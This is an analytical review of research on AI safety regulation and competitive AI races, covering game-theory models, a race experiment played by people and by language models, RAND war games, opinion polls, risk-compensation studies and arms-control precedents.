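Many AI products involve at least two companies. One builds a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens if a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

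A regulator first announces any requirements. The general-purpose developer then invests in performance and safety. The specialist sees what the developer has done, adds its own investment and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue, but each pays for its own work.

In the simplest case, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. A company that adds some amount of safety pays the square of that amount. Performance works the same way, and the safety rules below do not affect it. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, and the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

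Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the level the companies already reach. The developer knows that if it invests nothing in safety, the specialist will have to supply the whole 0.4. Investing nothing saves the developer 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.05 in revenue. The developer therefore stops investing in safety, and the product becomes less safe than it was without the rule.

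The same formulas give the results of other requirements:

| Requirement | Safety the developer adds | Safety the specialist adds | Safety of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Finished product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Finished product must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| General-purpose model must reach 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| General-purpose model must reach 0.5 and finished product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

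Here, a requirement of between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe than it was without regulation. Below that range, the developer keeps contributing because it would lose more revenue than it saved by doing nothing. Above the range, the product is safer than without regulation, though the developer still leaves the work to the specialist until the requirement exceeds 0.75. Beyond that level, the specialist would rather leave the market than do all the work, so the developer has to start helping again.

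The rule in the last row doubles the safety of the product and also raises each company's total profit by a sixth. The companies could not get the same result by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would gain by cutting back, and the developer would expect this. A law that binds both companies makes the promise believable.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, if costs follow a similar quadratic formula, a weak rule on the specialist can backfire whenever the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without the rule. It can still backfire if the companies renegotiate their revenue split. A rule on both companies can also backfire if it requires too little of the developer, but a rule on the developer alone does not.

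All this depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, the companies would provide none without regulation, and a weak rule could not make things worse. That may better describe catastrophic risks, since each customer gets little of the benefit of preventing a disaster that would harm everyone.

In the model, safety is also a single quantity that the specialist can only increase. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that a company that adapts an AI model can remove its safety features or make it more capable, sometimes cheaply. A rule that covered only the original developer might miss much of the danger. Laufer himself cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model is "not a measure of any existing law".

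Laufer and colleagues show formally how a developer can become less careful when the rules apply to somebody else. Their result counts against partial measures, particularly rules that cover the uses of AI but not the general-purpose models underneath. It does not count against a binding limit on capability, because that limit applies to the developer, which cannot comply by leaving the work to a customer.

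A weak or local limit is more likely to make developers less careful. If a government restricted only the companies that turn AI models into products, the developers of those models might do less safety work. Something similar could happen between countries if the importing country had to make the AI safe and the exporting country did not, though Laufer and colleagues do not model this.

### A later and larger failure

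The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more sweeping argument against protection. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would therefore be wrong to give it to her.

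Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the consequences to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by the first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

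If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which premise is false. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists to maintain aircraft. Those precautions do not obviously allow the instruments or aircraft to become more and more dangerous.

Suppose AI gains 1 unit of capability a year and a failure does 1 unit of harm for each unit of capability. If the chance of failure is 20% a year, the first failure comes after five years on average and does 5 units of harm. A safety measure that halves this chance delays the first failure to ten years on average and raises its harm to 10 units.

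The result changes if the danger eventually ends. Suppose developers learn to control AI completely after ten years, if it has not failed by then. The safety measure then lowers the expected harm of a first failure from 3.4 units to 3.0. A failure would still do more harm on average than one without the measure, but the chance of avoiding a failure rises from 11% to 35%. If the danger ends after five years, the measure cuts the expected harm by a third.

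Cappelen and colleagues use the term "optimists" for people who reject the first premise. To answer the argument, optimists have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, because making failures rarer would only postpone the first one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this is possible, since safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches. It also requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. AI could help with safety, but even if its ability to protect people usually kept up with its ability to harm them, one brief lapse could be disastrous.

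These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they do not make failure certain. If the chance of failure started at 10% a year and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would be about 19%. Optimists can be right even if safety is imperfect at the start, but the danger has to shrink quickly enough, which is a demanding condition.

Another reply is to look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack will then be on the town. Likewise, safety measures might prevent smaller AI disasters before one that nobody can stop. They answer that nobody can be sure such a disaster is coming. A small disaster might prompt people to prevent a larger one, and AI that seems safe might attract more money and bring the final disaster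 sooner. They accept that the overall effect is complicated.

People might also learn more from a serious first failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This assumes that each climb starts from the ground, but after an accident, AI developers would normally keep the capabilities they had already built, and could go on to a larger failure later. A small early failure spares people a larger one only if it leads them to stop or change course. Cappelen and colleagues admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks that only a large failure would end the climbing for good.

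Others would accept the risk because advanced AI could cure diseases and do much other good before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues call this a gamble because the same power could produce a terrible virus as easily as a cure.

Safeguards can reduce the harm from a failure as well as its likelihood. A net under a climber breaks her fall, while handles fixed to the rock both help her climb and give her something to grab when she slips. Cappelen and colleagues concede that a measure like the handles could be worth having even if it led to a fall from higher up. But they think most ways of limiting the damage will be too unreliable against very powerful AI, and some harm, such as loss of life, cannot be undone.

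The second premise also has a limit if there is a maximum amount of harm that AI can do. Once AI can do that much, more capability doesn't make a failure worse, so delaying the failure gives people more time without increasing the harm.

The climbing argument counts against partial safety measures, but if anything it supports containment. Cappelen and colleagues say that taking it seriously could lead to bans on some AI research or to restrictions on hardware. A binding limit on capability keeps the climber near the ground. In the numerical example, under a limit of 3 units, no failure could do more than 3 units of harm. If capability stayed at that limit, halving the yearly chance of failure would halve the average harm per year.

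The argument is a stronger objection to pacing, because pacing is meant to let developers go on to more powerful AI with better safeguards. Pacing makes sense only if the extra time could prevent a disastrous failure or greatly reduce the harm. A weak limit might be even worse. It could prevent small, visible accidents at companies that comply while others secretly build more powerful AI, so the first failure anyone notices could be a large one.

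## Experiments, war games and surveys on racing and restraint

Unlike the competitors in the models, real people misjudge odds and react to one another in ways that payoff tables don't predict. Researchers have tested how people behave in a simple AI race, and RAND has asked policymakers and experts to role-play a larger one.

### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up strangers recruited online. Each participant played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and both companies' progress. From the fifth round on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine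 rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end.

Participants earned points worth 2p each. If both played Safe, each got 1 point for the round, and if both played Unsafe, each got 2. If only one played Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points. If they tied, they split the 100 points.

Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

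From these rules, it is possible to work out what each player would earn on average over nine rounds:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the players have no common interest in restraint. At 60% and 90%, both would do much better if they were both careful.

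Although the game penalizes constant recklessness, a little of it can raise a player's expected score, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. If one player never plays Unsafe and the other does so once in nine rounds, the second player wins by half a step and, even in the 90% group, has only a 10% chance of a setback. That player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie.

### More risk made little difference

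Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict how often they played Unsafe.

Neither prediction held up. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. At that rate, a winner in the 90% group had about an even chance of losing everything. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

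Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original theory predicted. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that risk does matter when it is low enough. However, the groups took part at different times and came from different mixes of countries. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe play is not statistically significant after accounting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

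Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report that in the model's main version, Unsafe play falls from 98% when the maximum risk is 60% to 2% when it is 90%. Real people showed no such switch, and the model fits their behaviour best when its players copy success so weakly that payoffs barely affect their choices.

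### Copying a rival, and falling behind

After their predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round. In one version of the analysis, a previous Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds by 2.4, enough to turn an even chance of playing Unsafe into a 70% chance. Likewise, participants were more likely to play Safe after their opponent had done so.

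The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. Falling behind is associated with more Unsafe play only when the analysis lets the effect of position depend on both players' last moves, and then mainly when both had just played Safe. Even that result is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for each player's first choice. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were behind tended to play Unsafe less often.

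A player who was far behind also had a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. Only winners risked a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect an extra 1.4 points for every Unsafe round at no risk. An AI company in second place doesn't have this protection, because its AI could still cause a disaster.

The finding about copying is also less secure than it first appears. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that analysis, the best predictor of a player's move was the player's own last move, and people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to play it again. The opponent's last move was a weaker predictor and narrowly missed statistical significance.

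Each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against concluding that one move caused the next. Pham and colleagues tried to predict people's choices from both players' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. Their predictions scored 54% on a measure where guessing would score 50%, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

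### Heavier penalties or less pressure

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that governments should focus on easing competition and encouraging cooperation, not only on the risks to each developer. Their experiment gives more support to doubts about penalties than to easing competition. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on behaviour. But every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules, so the experiment didn't test whether people would be more careful under less pressure. Testing that would require shrinking the prize, sharing it out or letting the players agree on a speed limit. They suggest testing a coordinated slowdown, along with monitoring and liability.

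The result does not show that penalties are useless either, because the penalty for one Unsafe round in this game was small compared with the prize that the round could win. Disqualifying a player after a single Unsafe round would be very different, since it would make a narrow lead worthless. Han and colleagues' earlier theoretical work likewise suggests that a penalty works only if it puts the prize at risk.

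The game was also unusually open, since players learned at once what their rivals had done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness helps firms hold back, yet more than half of all choices in the game were Unsafe. Openness lets people copy recklessness as easily as restraint, so it may do little good unless the players have also agreed what to do with the information. In this experiment they could not communicate, and they could punish each other only by speeding up.

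The experiment differs from an AGI race mainly in that each player risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI system that escaped human control could harm everyone. People might take more care when their choices could hurt others, or less care when a rival could ruin them anyway, and this experiment cannot show which. The players were also strangers who acted alone for about 20 minutes with a few pounds at stake.

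The experiment also does not measure complacency, because participants knew the maximum risk from the start and nobody introduced a safeguard halfway through to see whether they relaxed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, funded work by Han on safe behaviour in AI races, although he and Fernández Domingos report their failed predictions openly.

### Language models in the same race

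AI systems may one day advise on such decisions or make them, and some researchers already use them as stand-ins for people. Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play the same two-player game against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, respectively. People were in the middle at 56%, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

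The models also reacted very differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, a sharp switch that people did not make. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time whatever the risk. Gemini 3 Flash always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%.

People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped the races by similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. The human players' races included all 11, while all the Claude Opus 5 races they compared fell into two. A war game in which copies of one model played every role would therefore miss much of what people might do.

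When Pham and colleagues told a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured appetite for risk made no difference. How recklessly a model plays may therefore depend largely on its instructions, so such a simulation is poor evidence that competition itself makes players reckless.

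It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed with the story used to present the game. It never played Unsafe when the story was about developing technology, but played it up to about a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. Pham and colleagues did not run this check on the seven models in the main comparison, so those models may have made their choices without understanding the odds.

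### Races with more players

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan, more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues looked at races among three, four and five players, though only with the two OpenAI models:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% Unsafe | 22% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

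Unsafe play did not rise steadily in either model. This is weak evidence against the theory, because adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

These races help explain why the effect of falling behind is hard to measure. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the executive was described as risk-loving, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think this is because Unsafe play puts players in front, so the leaders tend to be those who were reckless all along. The same could be true of people, since winners in the human experiment had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

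### Officials in a simulated crisis

War games recruit people who know more about government than the average online volunteer, and give them a richer scenario to discuss. Rich Girven of RAND says his team ran 52 two-hour sessions of its "Day After AGI" exercises in about a year, using nine different crises. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. They played for more than 1,400 hours in total, or about 13 people per session. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

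RAND explains that the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and presents a crisis. The players discuss what the crisis means for the United States and recommend what the president should do.

One of these crises is a race to AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of it. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a test it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for help.

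Players often wanted to speed up American AGI development by investing in it and loosening energy regulations. They also saw ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified government data. Those who believed that the first country to develop AGI would have an advantage were more willing to consider options that would help American developers but might destabilise relations with China. They also favoured a response so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

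Given the same news, players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended holding China back or accelerating American progress, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. In the terms of the simple two-country game, they disagreed about the size of the first-mover advantage and of the shared harm, so some saw a race they had to win and others saw a trust game.

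This is useful evidence that beliefs about AGI affect what well-informed people recommend, though it doesn't show how many officials hold each belief. The players also recognized that they knew little, and wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether China could keep to its timetable, whether the company had really built AGI, and whether coming first would bring a lasting advantage. A government that could do this might be less likely to panic over a false claim and better able to notice a real breakthrough.

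The scenario encourages players to race. China has already committed itself before they make any decisions, the deadline is a year away, and all the players are advising the American president. Nobody has to negotiate a limit with a Chinese team or live under one for years. The sessions can therefore show how Americans might react to a sudden Chinese challenge, but not whether the two countries could have avoided it or whether officials would relax after signing a treaty.

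Other RAND exercises deal with preparing for dangers from AI that has already spread. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans that rely on better biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of the spread of dangerous capabilities, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. A government could take all these precautions whether or not it limited AGI. Testing the worry about complacency would require a war game that starts with a limit already in force, to see whether the players still pay for the precautions.

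In Intelligence Rising, a longer-running tabletop exercise, players represent rival powers, including China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Rivals can therefore bargain with each other, which RAND's format does not allow. But every team sets out to develop radically transformative AI, so the race is built into the rules. The three lead facilitators drew lessons from games played between September 2020 and July 2024, under structured questioning by an independent party. Their long experience is valuable, but they know what the game is meant to teach and may more readily remember the sessions that best illustrated it.

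### What the public would support

Governments also have to consider what voters would accept. According to Roussel and colleagues, polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding. The second poll is a useful check because the institute's own Statement on Superintelligence takes a similar position, while Reuters/Ipsos was not campaigning for a prohibition.

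People can easily agree that a dangerous technology should be safe before anyone builds it without revealing what they would give up for that, such as earlier medical advances or a lead over China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As a sign of Chinese ambitions, it cited a plan announced by Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

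Someone could support a rule for every country but oppose one that bound only the United States. The 64% figure does not distinguish between the two, so it does not show whether Americans would still support a limit if China kept going. Players in Two Moonshots often wanted to speed up once they heard that China was racing. They were not a cross-section of the public, but their reaction is a reason to be careful about assuming that support would last.

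Roussel and colleagues also cite earlier figures. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute proposed that developers stop training AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, and about 60% of people supported the proposal. In a YouGov poll the same year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. If the two samples were similar, at least 17% of people supported the pause without being even somewhat concerned about extinction. Supporters of a slowdown may therefore have more ordinary worries about AI, which a treaty on superintelligence might not address.

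The 2023 figures and the 64% can't establish a trend, because a six-month pause and a lasting condition on superintelligence are different policies. Pollsters would need to ask the same question repeatedly to show that opinion had changed. A limit would also need China's agreement, and American opinion doesn't show what people there would support.

### What experts believe and what they want

Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

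Researchers who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily support a pause, though. One who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe might want everyone to stop, or might want the most careful company to build AGI first. The 2023 open letter is more direct evidence of support for a pause. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. But the signatories selected themselves, so we can't tell from their number how many of their colleagues disagree.

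Two months later, hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind also signed it, while their companies were competing to build more powerful AI. They may have feared a rival more than the technology, as some of the players in Two Moonshots may have, or they may have believed that their own company would handle it more safely.

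## Evidence on complacency from other risks and earlier technology bans

Researchers have studied whether safeguards make people less careful in car safety, HIV and climate change, but not in AI races. These studies are mostly about individuals, so past attempts by governments and scientists to restrain a technology are also useful evidence.

### Seat belts and racing cars

The belief that protection makes people careless owes much to the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied American car safety rules in 1975. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the seat belts and other devices the rules required. But Peltzman's research assistant estimated how many people would have died without the rules and could find no benefit, as Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. Peltzman concluded that drivers in safer cars took more risks.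 Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

Riskier driving can offset some or all of a safety device's benefit, but the device does net harm only if the riskier driving causes more deaths than the device prevents. Peltzman estimated that the offset was nearly complete, but he did not find that the rules caused more deaths than they prevented.

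Most later studies found a much smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some evidence of riskier driving, but the safety devices appeared to save far more lives than the riskier driving took. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts save fewer lives than the US road safety agency estimated, but found no significant evidence of more reckless driving. The savings may be smaller because the most dangerous drivers are the last to obey a seat belt law.

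*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that work to cover 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. In one analysis, the reduction grew from about 5% in the first year to nearly 9% after four years or more, so drivers do not seem to have gradually offset the benefit by driving less carefully.

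If belted drivers take more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect, should die. Anderson and colleagues found no such rise in their main analyses. A few alternative analyses did, including three of the four that gave more weight to populous states. Even a real rise would have to be large to cancel the benefit of belts. If four in five people killed on the roads are in vehicles, roughly the American share, a 7% fall in their deaths would save lives overall unless deaths among everyone else rose by at least 28%.

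Racing drivers behaved more as Peltzman expected. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* looks at Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and finds that drivers, on average, completely offset safety changes, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance of dying in a crash, which suggests that competitors take more risks when they expect to survive a mistake. The study covers only one sport over 11 seasons, but AI companies in a race are more like these drivers, who are rewarded for speed, than like commuters.

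### Believing in the protection

People may also become bolder without thinking about it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave participants an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although the helmet offered no protection in the experiment. The effect is hard to find on the road. In a systematic review of 23 studies, 18 found no support for a link between helmets and riskier behaviour, and in many of them helmeted cyclists rode more safely. Cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets, which could hide a small effect.

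Drugs that prevent HIV infection, known as pre-exposure prophylaxis or PrEP, show how much risk-taking depends on whether people believe they are protected. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes two reviews. One covered 18 studies of several groups and found no link between taking the drugs and riskier sex. But most of those studies were randomised trials, whose participants knew they might be taking a placebo. The other covered 16 studies of men who have sex with men, all of whom knew they were taking the real drug. Most of those studies found an increase in sex without condoms.

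This may also explain why the early trials didn't find what people had predicted. In a French survey, up to 27% of respondents said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less, according to *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis*. But none of the trials up to then had found riskier behaviour.

*Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users at a clinic in Madrid. They used condoms less, but their number of partners and recreational drug use stayed about the same. They caught other sexually transmitted infections at a very high rate. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that PrEP was the cause.

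Even if PrEP leads users to take more risks, this comes nowhere near cancelling its protection against HIV. PrEP is more than 99% effective, according to *Questioning risk compensation*, so a user would have to be exposed to HIV about 100 times as often to face the same risk as before. The added harm comes from diseases that PrEP does not prevent. Similarly, a limit on AGI could reduce the risk of loss of control but make people less careful about other risks, such as the misuse of existing AI.

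### Geoengineering and support for cutting emissions

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. Like a limit on AGI, it would protect everyone at once. Critics fear that the mere prospect of it will weaken support for cutting emissions.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this on 2,284 Americans. Participants read short texts on several subjects, so they could not tell that the study was about climate. One group's texts covered solar geoengineering, another's covered ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third group read nothing about climate. Participants could then give money earned in the study to a climate charity and follow a link to a climate petition. On a scale from 1 to 5, they also rated their support for a carbon tax and their intention to cut their own emissions.

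| | No climate text | Ordinary emissions cuts | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Followed the petition link | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

Reading about geoengineering made no statistically significant difference compared with reading nothing about climate. The tests rule out a change of 5 percentage points or more in the share who gave to the charity. But only about 15% gave, so a smaller drop could still matter.

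People who read about ordinary emissions cuts were keener to cut their own emissions than people who read about geoengineering. This is the largest gap in the ratings, and going by the published averages, chance alone would rarely produce one that big. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's main analysis did not test this comparison, so the result is only suggestive. If the gap is real, the problem may be less that a backup plan makes people complacent than that discussing it takes time away from the main plan.

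Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, ran Facebook adverts for an American environmental group, with a combined sample of about 340,000. Mentioning geoengineering made little difference to how many people "liked" the group or signed up for its newsletter, except when the message was extreme. These are small commitments, so the experiment can't show how people would respond if they had to make a substantial sacrifice.

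How people describe a safeguard seems to affect whether it breeds complacency. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, an overview of the research, cites an experiment that used negative, neutral and very positive descriptions of geoengineering. Support for cutting emissions fell only when the description called geoengineering a great solution that left little more to do. Similarly, a government that presented a limit on AGI as the end of the problem might invite more complacency than one that presented it as a way to buy time.

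People may also overestimate how complacent others will be. In a climate game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, people playing citizens did not reduce their efforts because of geoengineering, but people playing policymakers somewhat expected them to. Officials who overestimate complacency in this way could reject a useful safeguard.

SRM360 warns that studies of individuals don't show how companies, interest groups or governments would react. In the economic model in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), geoengineering lowers the optimal carbon tax and so raises emissions. It also discourages research on removing carbon dioxide from the air. A risk that geoengineering will suddenly stop can reverse that effect, but in the baseline case only after carbon dioxide has reached 706 parts per million, far above today's level. People may therefore not prepare until late, even if they know a safeguard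 might fail.

### The Baruch Plan

Supporters of a limit on AGI often point out that people have held back from dangerous technologies before. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argues that these precedents show that building AGI is a choice, but accepts that the comparisons are imperfect. The first big attempt to set a limit in the nuclear age failed before anyone had accepted one.

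In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. American advisers had concluded that inspectors alone could not keep national atomic programmes peaceful. Only the authority would be allowed to run such facilities, so a country found running one would clearly be cheating.

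Baruch also wanted to stop any country from vetoing punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic bombs and then work out the controls, and it refused to give up its veto. The commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

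Neither country paused its nuclear weapons work during the talks. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, and Soviet scientists continued a crash programme that Stalin had expanded in 1945. They tested their first bomb in August 1949, when American intelligence still thought mid-1953 the most likely date. So the Americans badly underestimated Soviet progress even without a treaty to make them complacent. They had kept watching for a test, though, and an aircraft picked up radioactive debris from it within a week.

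### The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, though they may keep dangerous germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

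The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon renounced them without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His government thought the weapons unreliable and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also did not want to encourage smaller countries to acquire a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people. These views made it easier to accept a treaty that nobody could verify, since the United States expected to lose little if others cheated.

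The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. Soon after signing it, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Scientists had persuaded them that genetic engineering, then new, could produce better weapons. At its peak the whole weapons programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, who worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax and developed strains that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described a factory in Kazakhstan that could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

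This is the strongest precedent for the claim that containment breeds complacency. The United States disarmed, while the Soviet Union signed the same treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments did not grasp the programme's size for about 15 years. But fully supporting the claim would require evidence that the treaty made those governments less watchful.

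American officials did suspect the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Newspapers reported in 1975 that they were worried about new Soviet plants. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States publicly demanded an explanation in 1980. In 1984 President Reagan formally told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. American spending on defence against biological weapons also rose during the 1980s.

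Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the ban on biological weapons, but they could not confirm it. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to end America's own programme, found this explanation plausible, but later led the investigation that disproved it. In 1981 the American government accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin, "yellow rain", for use in South-East Asia. Many scientists concluded that the supposed toxin was bee droppings, and this made later accusations easier to dismiss. Western governments began to understand Biopreparat, the agency behind much of the Soviet programme, only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

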